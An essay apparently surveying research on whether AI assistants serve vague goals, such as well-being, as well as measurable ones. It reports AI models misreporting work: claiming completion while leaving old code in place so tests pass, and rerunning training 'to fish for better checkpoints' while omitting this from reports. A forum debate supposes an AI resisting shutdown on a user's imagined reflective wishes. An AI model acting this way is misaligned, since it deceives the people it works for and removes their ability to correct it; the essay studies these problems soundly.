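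A conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood for a while. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot reported greater momentary well-being than people who wrote in a journal about the same topics. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked AI advice above the most popular human answers on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. However, the experts judged only the replies, as raters do in training. GPT-4o was one of the models whose advice they liked, but Luettgau and colleagues found that people who acted on GPT-4o's advice were no happier than people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

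Newer trials have looked mostly at how people relate to the assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the model had a memory of earlier conversations, a summary of the person's answers to a personal questionnaire, or neither. How competent, useful and close to them people found the AI depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. The researchers asked participants about closeness, reliance and willingness to disclose, but not whether their relationships had improved.

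### Whether business advice raises profits

A firm's request for more profit might seem much easier to satisfy. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a randomised trial in Kenya that tested this with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses such as car washes and food stalls. Half could consult an AI adviser through WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI before.

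The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to carry out different suggestions.

This result is awkward for a simple version of the counter-view, because profit is a clearly measurable target and the adviser still didn't raise it on average. The Kenyan owners had to judge which of a dozen plausible suggestions suited their own shop, and those who already had good judgement benefited most. Similarly, Ruth's gain from a question in the earlier example depended on how well she could answer it.

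An assistant might therefore do more good by improving the principal's judgement than by giving more advice. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested Vantage, a tool students use to practise business skills. At four sites, 36 students who had used it scored 67.6 percent on a final business plan, against 60.5 percent for 16 who had not. With so few students, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The result is encouraging, but the students were not running firms, so nobody knows whether better plans would have earned them more money.

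### Understanding a request and achieving it

An assistant can understand someone perfectly and still fail to help, but most of these experiments measure only understanding or only helpfulness. Laban and Hayashi, like Wu and colleagues, began with a complete task, revealed it to the model gradually and checked whether the model reached the right result. This is a good test of how well a model recovers a goal that someone could have written down. The advice trials tracked people's lives after they received advice, but seldom varied how well the assistant understood them.

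Luettgau and colleagues varied how much information the assistant had about the user. Half of the people who discussed a problem talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their personal details and their answers to questions about that part of their lives. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Their well-being at the follow-up was slightly better than that of people whose assistant had no such information, but no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. The extra information improved the advice a little, or at least made it easier to accept, but poor understanding of the user does not seem to have been the main problem.

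Financial advice shows how far an assistant can get with little understanding of the individual. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI answered ordinary people's questions about money. The answers discussed liquidity, meaning how easily someone can get at their savings, in 83 percent of cases, although only 6 percent of users had mentioned it. Most of the simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, while about 40 percent of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000, so sensible defaults would probably help many of them. But MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that AI struggles to adjust people's spending after a shock to their income, which is when general principles are least sufficient. Someone with an unusual goal, such as saving for one extravagant year at sea, may not want the standard plan either.

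The evidence is therefore stronger for the reply's second premise, that an assistant can find out what a person wants, than for its third, that it can then pursue that aim as well as it would pursue a metric. The rise in clarifying questions shows how quickly developers can make assistants better at finding out what people want, at least where people could state their goal if asked. The outcome trials used older models and lasted weeks or months, so they don't show what current assistants could do for someone over several years. They do show a practical difference between people with measurable goals and people with vague ones. A Kenyan shopkeeper could check the accounts after six months and stop taking the advice if it wasn't helping, whereas most of the British participants followed their advice without any similar record to check.

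## What if the person or group has not decided what it wants?

In Ruth's example, one of the assistant's hypotheses was right from the start, and a good question or a trial could reveal which. The couple who can't decide whether to have a child are a harder case, because they have no settled preference for the assistant to discover.

According to the reply, an assistant can help undecided people think. Whether this serves their wishes or creates them depends on how far those wishes have formed before anyone asks about them.

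### Preferences that form in the asking

*The Construction of Preference* (1995) is the psychologist Paul Slovic's review of decades of research on people's preferences. Slovic thought the evidence best fitted the view that people form preferences when asked for them. He compared this to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," rather than one who calls them as he sees them or as they are.

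Some of that evidence came from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safer one gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average, both are worth 9 chips:

- Safer bet: 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9
- Riskier bet: 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9

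People first chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the riskier one, so the preference they expressed depended on which question they were asked.

Slovic argues that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as their answer. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win, which is also in money, and doesn't adjust it down enough. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners or cinema passes, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

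Ruth's assistant could cause the same reversal by accident. She might say teaching if it asks which job she would rather do, but nursing if it asks what each job is worth to her in pounds a year, because salary will probably weigh more heavily in her answer. Both questions are sensible, but if the casino result extends to careers, asking for a number gives measurable goals a small advantage before the assistant has done any work.

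The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A firm that adjusts its prices every week works under similar conditions, but the couple will make their decision only once or twice.

A meaningless number can affect how much people say they would pay for something. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the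 bottom fifth offered $16. Because the numbers are effectively random, the groups should have had the same tastes. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* concludes that one person could value an item at $10 or $30 depending on accidents of this kind.

The students were much more consistent about which products they preferred. Over 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will offer more than $25 for a rare one, and anyone who saw only the later answers would think the person had settled preferences from the start. An assistant that learns from Ruth's choices could make the same mistake and assume she already had preferences that its own first question had set.

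Trying something out doesn't necessarily help people decide what it is worth to them. In another of their experiments, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. In the rounds that followed, the first group asked for an average of about 40 cents to hear it and the second about 60, although both knew what the noise was like. Ruth may therefore learn what teaching is like from a few days in a classroom and still not know how much salary she should give up for it.

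Later experiments with arbitrary numbers have had mixed results. The research blog Data Colada argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that one reported failure to replicate the effect was entirely consistent with the original result. But when 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a die to set their own starting number, the number had no detectable effect on the price they wanted for a bottle of wine. The effect may be weaker for familiar goods, or when people can see that the number is random. The evidence for Slovic's reversals is stronger, because sceptics repeatedly tried and failed to remove them.

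Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from earlier researchers, that preferences are "more like the product of architecture than of archaeology". They aren't built from nothing, though. Ruth needs sleep whether or not anyone asks about it, but she may not have decided how much pay she would give up for free evenings or more meaningful work. The assistance game assumes that she has decided and that the assistant only has to discover her answer. If she hasn't, the assistant's questions help form her answer.

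### How far a conversation can move someone

An assistant that talks to someone every day has many more ways to influence them than mentioning a number. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) measured how far a single conversation can change political views, using nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model optimised as heavily as the researchers could manage for persuasion shifted people's agreement with a position by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In follow-ups a month later, more than a third of the effect of conversation remained.

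The researchers had told these models to persuade, which a sincere assistant would not try to do. People may also hold their plans for a family more firmly than their opinions on policy. But in the experiments, tailoring the argument to the individual did little to make the models more persuasive, while filling the conversation with factual claims helped a lot. A sincere assistant also uses facts and has to choose among them. If it tells the couple about sleepless nights and the price of childcare because those facts are easy to find, it may unintentionally put them off having a child. The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate, so a change of mind is weak evidence that someone has learned something true.

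The assistant can reduce its influence by asking the couple the same question in several ways and telling them when their answers conflict, so they can decide which answer to keep. It can't remove its influence entirely, because saying nothing leaves them with whatever they last heard from somebody else.

### Choices that change the person who makes them

Some choices would be difficult even if nobody influenced the person making them. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted. They say you will be too, but that you can't understand why until you become a vampire. You can't tell whether they have discovered something wonderful or the bite has changed what they want.

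Paul argues that having a first child is like this. A couple can't compare life as parents with life without children beforehand, because they can't know what being a parent is like until they are parents. In the same way, someone who has never seen colour can't learn from a description what light blue looks like. Parenthood is also likely to change what the couple care about, so they don't know what standard they will use to judge the result. They can't undo the choice if it turns out badly.

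An assistant could easily collect accounts from thousands of parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections to Paul that make this look promising. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some idea of parenthood. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe. It would be reasonable to look inside because everyone else enjoyed it, even without knowing what the experience was like.

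The couple have less reason to rely on reports, because parents' experiences differ. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of all mothers describe it as miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't assume that her own chance is 50 percent. An assistant with good data could look for parents who once resembled this couple and give the couple a better estimate than their friends could. Paul would reply that the assistant still can't tell them what parenthood will be like for them.

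Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes a way to deal with changing preferences. A person's past, present and future selves each value the possible outcomes, and the person combines these values, giving each self some weight. To simplify, suppose the couple now rate a childless life at 7 and parenthood at 5. If they stay childless, their ratings won't change. If they have a child, they will come to rate parenthood at 9. Giving their present selves a weight of w and their future selves the rest, the two options are worth:

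- Having a child: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w
- Staying childless: 7

Having a child scores higher if w is less than 0.5. A good assistant could estimate the ratings by studying other couples, but no amount of data can settle w, because the couple have to choose how much their present selves count. The calculation also depends on a 9 from a parent meaning the same as a 9 from someone without children, which philosophers dispute. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as though they were other people.

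Some people would give their future selves no say. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change his politics. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. If he were instructing an assistant, it would betray him by serving the wishes of the rich man he might become.

Paul's favoured solution, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, is to reframe the decision. The couple can ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become. They can answer this now, and an assistant can help them think it through. But this is a different question from which life would be better for them, and the assistant cannot use their answer to work out which option would make them happier.

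### What people would want after thinking longer

Alignment researchers often respond to these problems by appealing to preferences on reflection, meaning what a person would want after thinking longer and knowing more. Christiano and Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, debated this idea in the comments on Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The essay is about whether people can gather money and influence before deciding how to use them, but much of the discussion was about whose preferences the AI should follow in the meantime.

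Christiano said that "preference" should usually mean the preference a person would have on reflection, not the one they express. One reason is that people can't always tell whether they are in control. Suppose an assistant handles a couple's money and they feel in charge, but they misunderstand what it is doing. Their feeling of control isn't evidence that they have control. Christiano thinks an AI should give them the control and information they would recognise as real if they fully understood the situation.

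The present user might still dislike what such an AI does. Christiano did not expect this to happen if the AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough to follow the debate itself. If it ever refused correction, it would be right on average.

Issa Rice, another commenter, found this confusing. The present user and the reflective user would disagree about many things, since reflection is meant to change the user's views. If the AI sides with the reflective user, the present user will probably be unhappy. Wei Dai shared this worry and applied it to the off switch. If the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that the reflective user would want it to keep running, it might resist the present user's attempt to shut it down.

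Christiano replied that accepting correction should be relatively easy for an AI to learn. He hoped the AI would either accept correction or do something its user would like even better on reflection, unless it made a predictable mistake that a smart enough AI might avoid. Wei Dai answered that, besides the user's wish to stay in control, the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect, apply it to the right person, and start from an accurate picture of that person's mind. Otherwise, it could understand that the user wants to be able to correct it, but reflect badly on the user's behalf and conclude that a wiser version of the user would not want that.

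Christiano conceded that the AI has to be trying to do the right thing, although nobody has a clear definition of what that is, and thought this was the main way the plan was likely to fail. Christiano also conceded that a person's reflective self might turn out to be selfish and opposed to the present one, in which case its verdict would not capture what the person really wants, but still considered some idealised process of reflection the best available way to find out. Christiano granted, too, that it might be safer to build AI that always accepts correction, even where people would not want this on reflection.

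Wei Dai did not argue that AI should simply obey the present user. People make many mistakes about their own goals, and an AI that respects all of those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands and pursues what they really want. Wei Dai left open the possibility that an AI could learn to reflect properly, but said this wasn't obviously true and that nobody seemed to have defended the claim.

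The assistant can still help the undecided couple stay informed and keep control of their affairs before it knows anything else about their goal, because they will probably be glad of both whatever they decide. This works less well when waiting is itself a choice. If the couple put off the decision for ten years to stay in control, they may no longer be able to have a child. The young Russian would rather bind his future self now than stay flexible.

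Christiano's essay adds that people who want to keep deciding are exposed to persuasion. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept that. Christiano also imagines a world in which it is easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. A measurable goal isn't always simple, but "double our income" is probably easier to explain than "live well". Undecided people could then drift towards goals like doubling their income even if their own assistants never pushed them.

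### A society that wants to be wiser

A society that says "make us wiser" has all of these problems, and no single member can speak for everyone. Some may think wisdom means knowing scripture, while others think it means following scientific evidence or caring for the weak. An assistant that chose one of these definitions would be taking sides in the argument it was supposed to help with.

*The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues, 2020) sets out a common model of wisdom, based on a survey of scientists who study it and a meeting in Toronto. One part of the model is a set of thinking habits, including recognising the limits of your knowledge, considering other perspectives and adapting to the situation. The other is a set of moral aims, such as seeking the truth and balancing your own interests against other people's.

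When a group has not decided what it wants, an assistant could start by asking its members questions. Before a town council votes on a flood wall, for example, the assistant could ask each councillor what evidence would change their mind and how the plan looks to tenants on the far side of the river. Many residents who disagree about scripture might still approve of such questions.

The model doesn't determine what the town should aim for. It mainly describes how individuals reason, and a town of thoughtful people can still have a badly designed council. It also reflects the view of researchers, and a community that values obedience to tradition might reject part of it. Progress is also hard to measure, because people who lack humility may be the least likely to notice this and could rate themselves highly on a questionnaire.

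If the assistant succeeded, the town might also change its mind about the goal. Suppose residents begin by defining wisdom as making better forecasts, and the council tracks how often its predictions come true. After five years, they conclude that they had neglected fairness and start holding longer meetings with more of the people affected. Their forecasts get no better, so the project has failed by its original measure, but the residents may think that learning to care about fairness was the wisest thing they did. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether they had become wiser or had just changed. The couple would face the same doubt if they became parents and were glad of it.

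### Finding words that a group can share

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested AI on a more limited task, helping people with different opinions agree on a statement. Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through discussion.

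Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the statement.

Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly drawn from across the UK.

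Successful revisions gave weight to the criticisms of people in the minority, so the machine wasn't just writing down the majority's opinion. *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick, Sheahan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind experiment in which researchers secretly left out some group members' opinions. Those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, which shows that the statements reflected what people in the group had said and were not just bland enough for anyone to accept.

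This is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views will support, but much weaker evidence that the groups became wiser. The Habermas Machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a factual error. Considering other people's criticisms resembles one of the habits in the common model, but the researchers measured agreement and the quality of the statements, not whether members became more humble or made better decisions later.

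It is also unclear why people's views moved closer together, because either of two causes would look like agreement from the outside. People may have learned something from each other, or they may have adopted a position from a fluent statement, much as Ariely's students used the first price as a precedent.

Another method produces several statements instead of one that everyone has to accept. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz, Parkes and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn survey participants' opinions into five statements, chosen so that each sizeable group would have one that represented it. The survey was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and 93 of 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. A town that hasn't decided what wisdom means might learn more from five statements that show how its residents disagree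 than from one they can all tolerate, but it would still have to decide what to do about the flood wall.

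## Is AI as good at vague goals as at measurable ones?

An assistant can try equally hard for two people and help one far more than the other. The advice trials suggest that sincere-sounding help with personal problems may achieve little. But they didn't also test the same assistant on a measurable goal, so they can't show whether it was worse at vague goals or just not very good at either. Hubinger has proposed two precise ways to make the comparison, and in 2026 several research groups tested models on work that is hard to check.

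### Two definitions of equal help

A value-neutral system is an AI system that helps many different goals about equally. Hubinger's first definition starts with a set of goals, Y, and imagines giving the system to each goal in turn. V_y stands for how well goal y can expect to do. The gain for each goal is V_y when the system works for it, minus V_y when the system does nothing. The neutrality score is the standard deviation of these gains, which measures how far they typically lie from their average:

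neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op), for each y in Y}

Here f(y) is what the system does when given goal y, and "no-op" means doing nothing. A lower score means a more neutral system.

Suppose the only two goals are revenue and general welfare, and the system adds 10 to revenue and 2 to welfare. Each gain is 4 away from the average of 6, so the standard deviation is 4. If the system instead adds 6 to each, the standard deviation is 0. The total gain is 12 in both cases, but the system helps both goals equally only in the second.

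An earlier version of the formula counted the size of each change but ignored its direction, so a system that added 6 to revenue and took 6 away from welfare would have looked neutral. Hubinger corrected this after Alex Turner, who researches how to measure an AI's impact, pointed it out, and the same system now scores 6.

The score measures only how evenly the system helps. A system that adds nothing to any goal scores a perfect 0. One that adds 12 to revenue and 4 to welfare scores the same 4 as before, although both goals gain more. The definition therefore suits a society worried about its share of influence better than it suits Ruth, who may not mind if a firm gains more than she does.

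Hubinger assumes that the gains are in comparable units, but there is no agreed way to convert between revenue and welfare. Measuring welfare in units a fifth of the size would raise its gain from 2 to 10 and reduce the standard deviation to 0, even though nobody's welfare had changed.

Another difficulty is that some goals are impossible to advance. One commenter gave the example of maximising the number of perpetual motion machines. If a system adds 6 to revenue, 6 to welfare and inevitably 0 to perpetual motion machines, its score rises from 0 to about 2.8, even though it has not favoured any goal over the others. Hubinger wants Y to contain only values that people might really want an AI to pursue, which excludes this case. But some vague goals may also be partly impossible. If Ruth wants to please her manager, her patients and her choir at once, a small gain may be the most any assistant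 could give her.

Hubinger's second definition deals with this better. It builds on a measure of "optimisation power" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. To calculate it, we rank every policy the system could have followed by how well it serves a goal, then find the smallest top slice of the ranking whose policies do no better, on average, than the system does. If that slice is a fraction q of all the policies, the system's optimisation power for the goal is −log₂ q bits, so each additional bit means the slice is half as large.

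A system that matches the top 0.1 percent of policies for revenue scores −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits. If it matches only the top 12.5 percent (one in eight) for welfare, it scores 3 bits. Hubinger again takes the standard deviation across goals, which here is about 3.5. If no one could add more than 2 to welfare, a system that added 2 would be among the very best and would score high in bits, even if its gain in revenue were much larger.

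The goal of producing perpetual motion machines is also a problem. Every policy produces none, so even the narrowest slice of policies does no better than the system, and the formula has no finite answer. Hubinger rules out goals of this kind.

The result in bits also depends on how much weight each policy gets in the ranking. Hubinger suggested giving simple policies more weight. A commenter replied that a policy for serving a complicated goal has to contain a description of that goal, which makes it rarer for reasons unrelated to skill. An assistant equally good at simple and complicated goals would then appear better at the complicated ones. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for the length of the description.

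That correction requires a full description of flourishing, which Ruth can't provide. Both definitions also require somebody to judge how well the vague goal has been met. They define what a gap between the two kinds of goal would be, but nobody can calculate that gap for the goals that are hardest to check.

### One person with both kinds of goal

A gap in skill can also harm a single person who has both kinds of goal. Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who wants Google to make money but presumably also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose an AI tries to do whatever Pichai tells it but is much better at making money for Google than at improving the world. Pichai has good reason to give it a lot of money and authority, because it can turn them into profit. He may not realise that his other values will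 lose out in the long run, or he may feel forced to continue because Google's competitors use similar systems.

One commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to limit how far it pursues the aims it understands until it has worked out the others. An intent-aligned assistant might do this without being told, because what Pichai wants includes all of his aims, not just the one he mentioned last. If it suspected that a plan to raise profit would damage something else he cared about, it would have a reason to stop and ask him.

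This is a good answer to the danger that one aim will damage another, but it doesn't narrow the gap in skill. Suppose the assistant limits the gain in profit to 2, to match the most it can do for the world. Its neutrality score improves from 4 to 0, but Pichai is worse off than he was with gains of 10 and 2. Holding back helps him only when pursuing profit would harm his other aims. The assistant also has to know that it is missing something, and somebody has to decide when it understands the other aims well enough to continue, which is hard to check.

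### Why training may cause a gap

Hubinger hoped that developers could separate an AI's general method of pursuing goals from the goals, then verify that the method favours no goal over another. The commenter who proposed restraint doubted that the two would separate cleanly. Current training gives some reason for this doubt, because a model gains much of its skill by practising particular kinds of task.

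A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed the check. A developer can run millions of attempts without anyone reading them. But Ruth might only be able to say once a month whether her life is improving, and she can't relive that month with different advice.

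Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because computers can check the solutions, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

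Developers can have people or other models grade hard-to-check work, but graders make mistakes. Information theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A check that always identifies the better of two answers provides one bit of information each time. A grader who is right with probability a provides:

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits

A verdict from a grader that is right 77 percent of the time provides about 0.22 bits of information, and one from a grader that is right 60 percent of the time provides only 0.03. A developer would need about 34 verdicts from the less accurate grader to learn as much as from one reliable check.

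Even that calculation holds only if the grader's mistakes are random. If a grader consistently prefers confident reports with tidy formatting, a million verdicts will train the model to write them. More feedback will then widen the gap between how helpful the reports look and how helpful they are.

### How skill could carry over

A model may still become good at tasks that nobody can score. To solve a long programming problem, it has to keep track of a plan, notice contradictions and test ideas before relying on them, and Ruth's assistant would need the same skills. Models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing about work, friendship and regret before they are trained on checkable problems. Baumann's argument about general intelligence therefore remains plausible even if the training signal is uneven.

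Progress on checkable tasks has been fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures it by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

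These figures alone can't show how far the skill carries over to other tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, written about an earlier set of tasks, argues that AI companies were already training on the kinds of task METR measured, such as cybersecurity challenges and machine learning engineering. The important range of task lengths then contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's time horizon. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.

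If practice with automatic checks produced only a narrow skill, models might do unusually well on tasks where they could easily check their work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looks for this pattern. GPT-5.4 inspected each METR task's environment and labeled the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no features, including whether a model could easily check its own score while working. The study then compares these features with how much better or worse four other models did than the task's length would predict.

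How easy a task's results were to check made no significant difference. The only feature with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one measure.

This result gives the reply only a little support. A computer could grade all of the tasks, so developers could have trained on similar ones whether or not the model could see its score as it worked. The researcher still believes that models are much stronger at some kinds of work than others, and guesses that it matters how similar the work is to the training tasks and whether the model can improve a solution in small steps. If so, some of the success that people attribute to checkability may come from the tasks being familiar.

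### Effort on work that is hard to check

Training can distort more than a model's skill. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks that had no simple automatic check, the models often stopped early, said they had finished and played down what was missing.

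In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the model described its work as an "additive approach". When asked directly whether it had made the change, the model acknowledged that it had not.

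The models did worst on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't assess the result. They seemed to "barely try at all" on these tasks. The researcher suspects that training had rewarded work that looked good to graders, and thinks the models were improving faster at making hard-to-check work look useful than at making it useful.

This is informed testimony, not a controlled comparison. The researcher deliberately gave the models very difficult tasks and left them to run unsupervised for long periods, and says this probably made the problems more common. It was also sometimes unclear whether a model had neglected part of a task or been unable to do it.

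An assistant that tries less hard when nobody can check its work isn't fully trying to do what its principal wants, so it isn't intent-aligned. Its failures therefore don't prove that an intent-aligned assistant would be worse at vague goals than at measurable ones. They do suggest that intent alignment is harder to achieve for vague goals, because weak feedback can teach an assistant to settle for work that only looks good. Even if developers corrected that motive, they would still have little feedback for improving the assistant's skill.

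The researcher gave a 70 percent chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced on tasks similarly close to the limit of what models could do, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. But the researcher thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one, and many questions about how to live are of this kind.

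Complaints of this sort continued into November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very intelligent but lacking wisdom. It could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted, which Mowshowitz had thought was no longer an issue. Mowshowitz also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz gathered was negative, though some people liked the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said future releases would prioritize making the models nicer to work with. If OpenAI can do that quickly, the weakness may reflect what the company has worked on so far.

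### Judging research that no computer can grade

Much of the 2026 testing of hard-to-check skills used AI research tasks, because AI companies want to automate that research. Research is very different from Ruth's life, but it includes decisions that only experienced people can assess.

One such decision is which project to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers considered each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

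Researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. Almost all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close enough to 50 percent that their results could have been due to chance, although those two were among the strongest models available for other kinds of work.

The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and a model that guessed at random would get 60 percent or more roughly one time in 25. Fable 5 did better than its overall score on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69 percent, which implies it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one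 answered it. An assistant with the same habit might give Ruth advice that matched the wording of her request but missed what would help her most.

The human standard is uncertain too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent before discussion, and it reached 77 percent partly because Baig and colleagues kept the clearest cases. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, the people agreed with each other more often than the models agreed with them.

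Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers the related skill of writing research proposals. Six models read only research available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals for what to do next across four fields. It then compared these with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

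Similarity to human work is a questionable measure of an idea's quality, because a model might have found something everyone else had missed. Experts therefore also reviewed the AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so most of them were probably not overlooked discoveries. Polished proposals for weak ideas are a particular problem for someone with a vague goal, who may have little except the presentation to judge by.

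### When a goal is measurable but still hard

Two further tests complicate a simple division between measurable and vague goals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

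GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better results, because they had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned these runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

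The models in this experiment fell far short of the target even though it was measurable. They lacked a new idea that worked and the ability to carry it out. Newer models that had probably memorized the human method from their training data did better but still didn't fully match it. A firm that asks an assistant for an original product may therefore be disappointed, even though it can count the sales.

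Measurement did protect Owen and Bye, though, because they could inspect the experiment's results and discount the inflated ones. If Ruth's assistant exaggerated how much its advice had helped her, she would have no separate figures to check its account against.

P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) reports a much better result on a different part of research. Models received a fixed problem and had to choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight open-ended tasks, and the researchers measured how much computing a model needed to match the best expert score.

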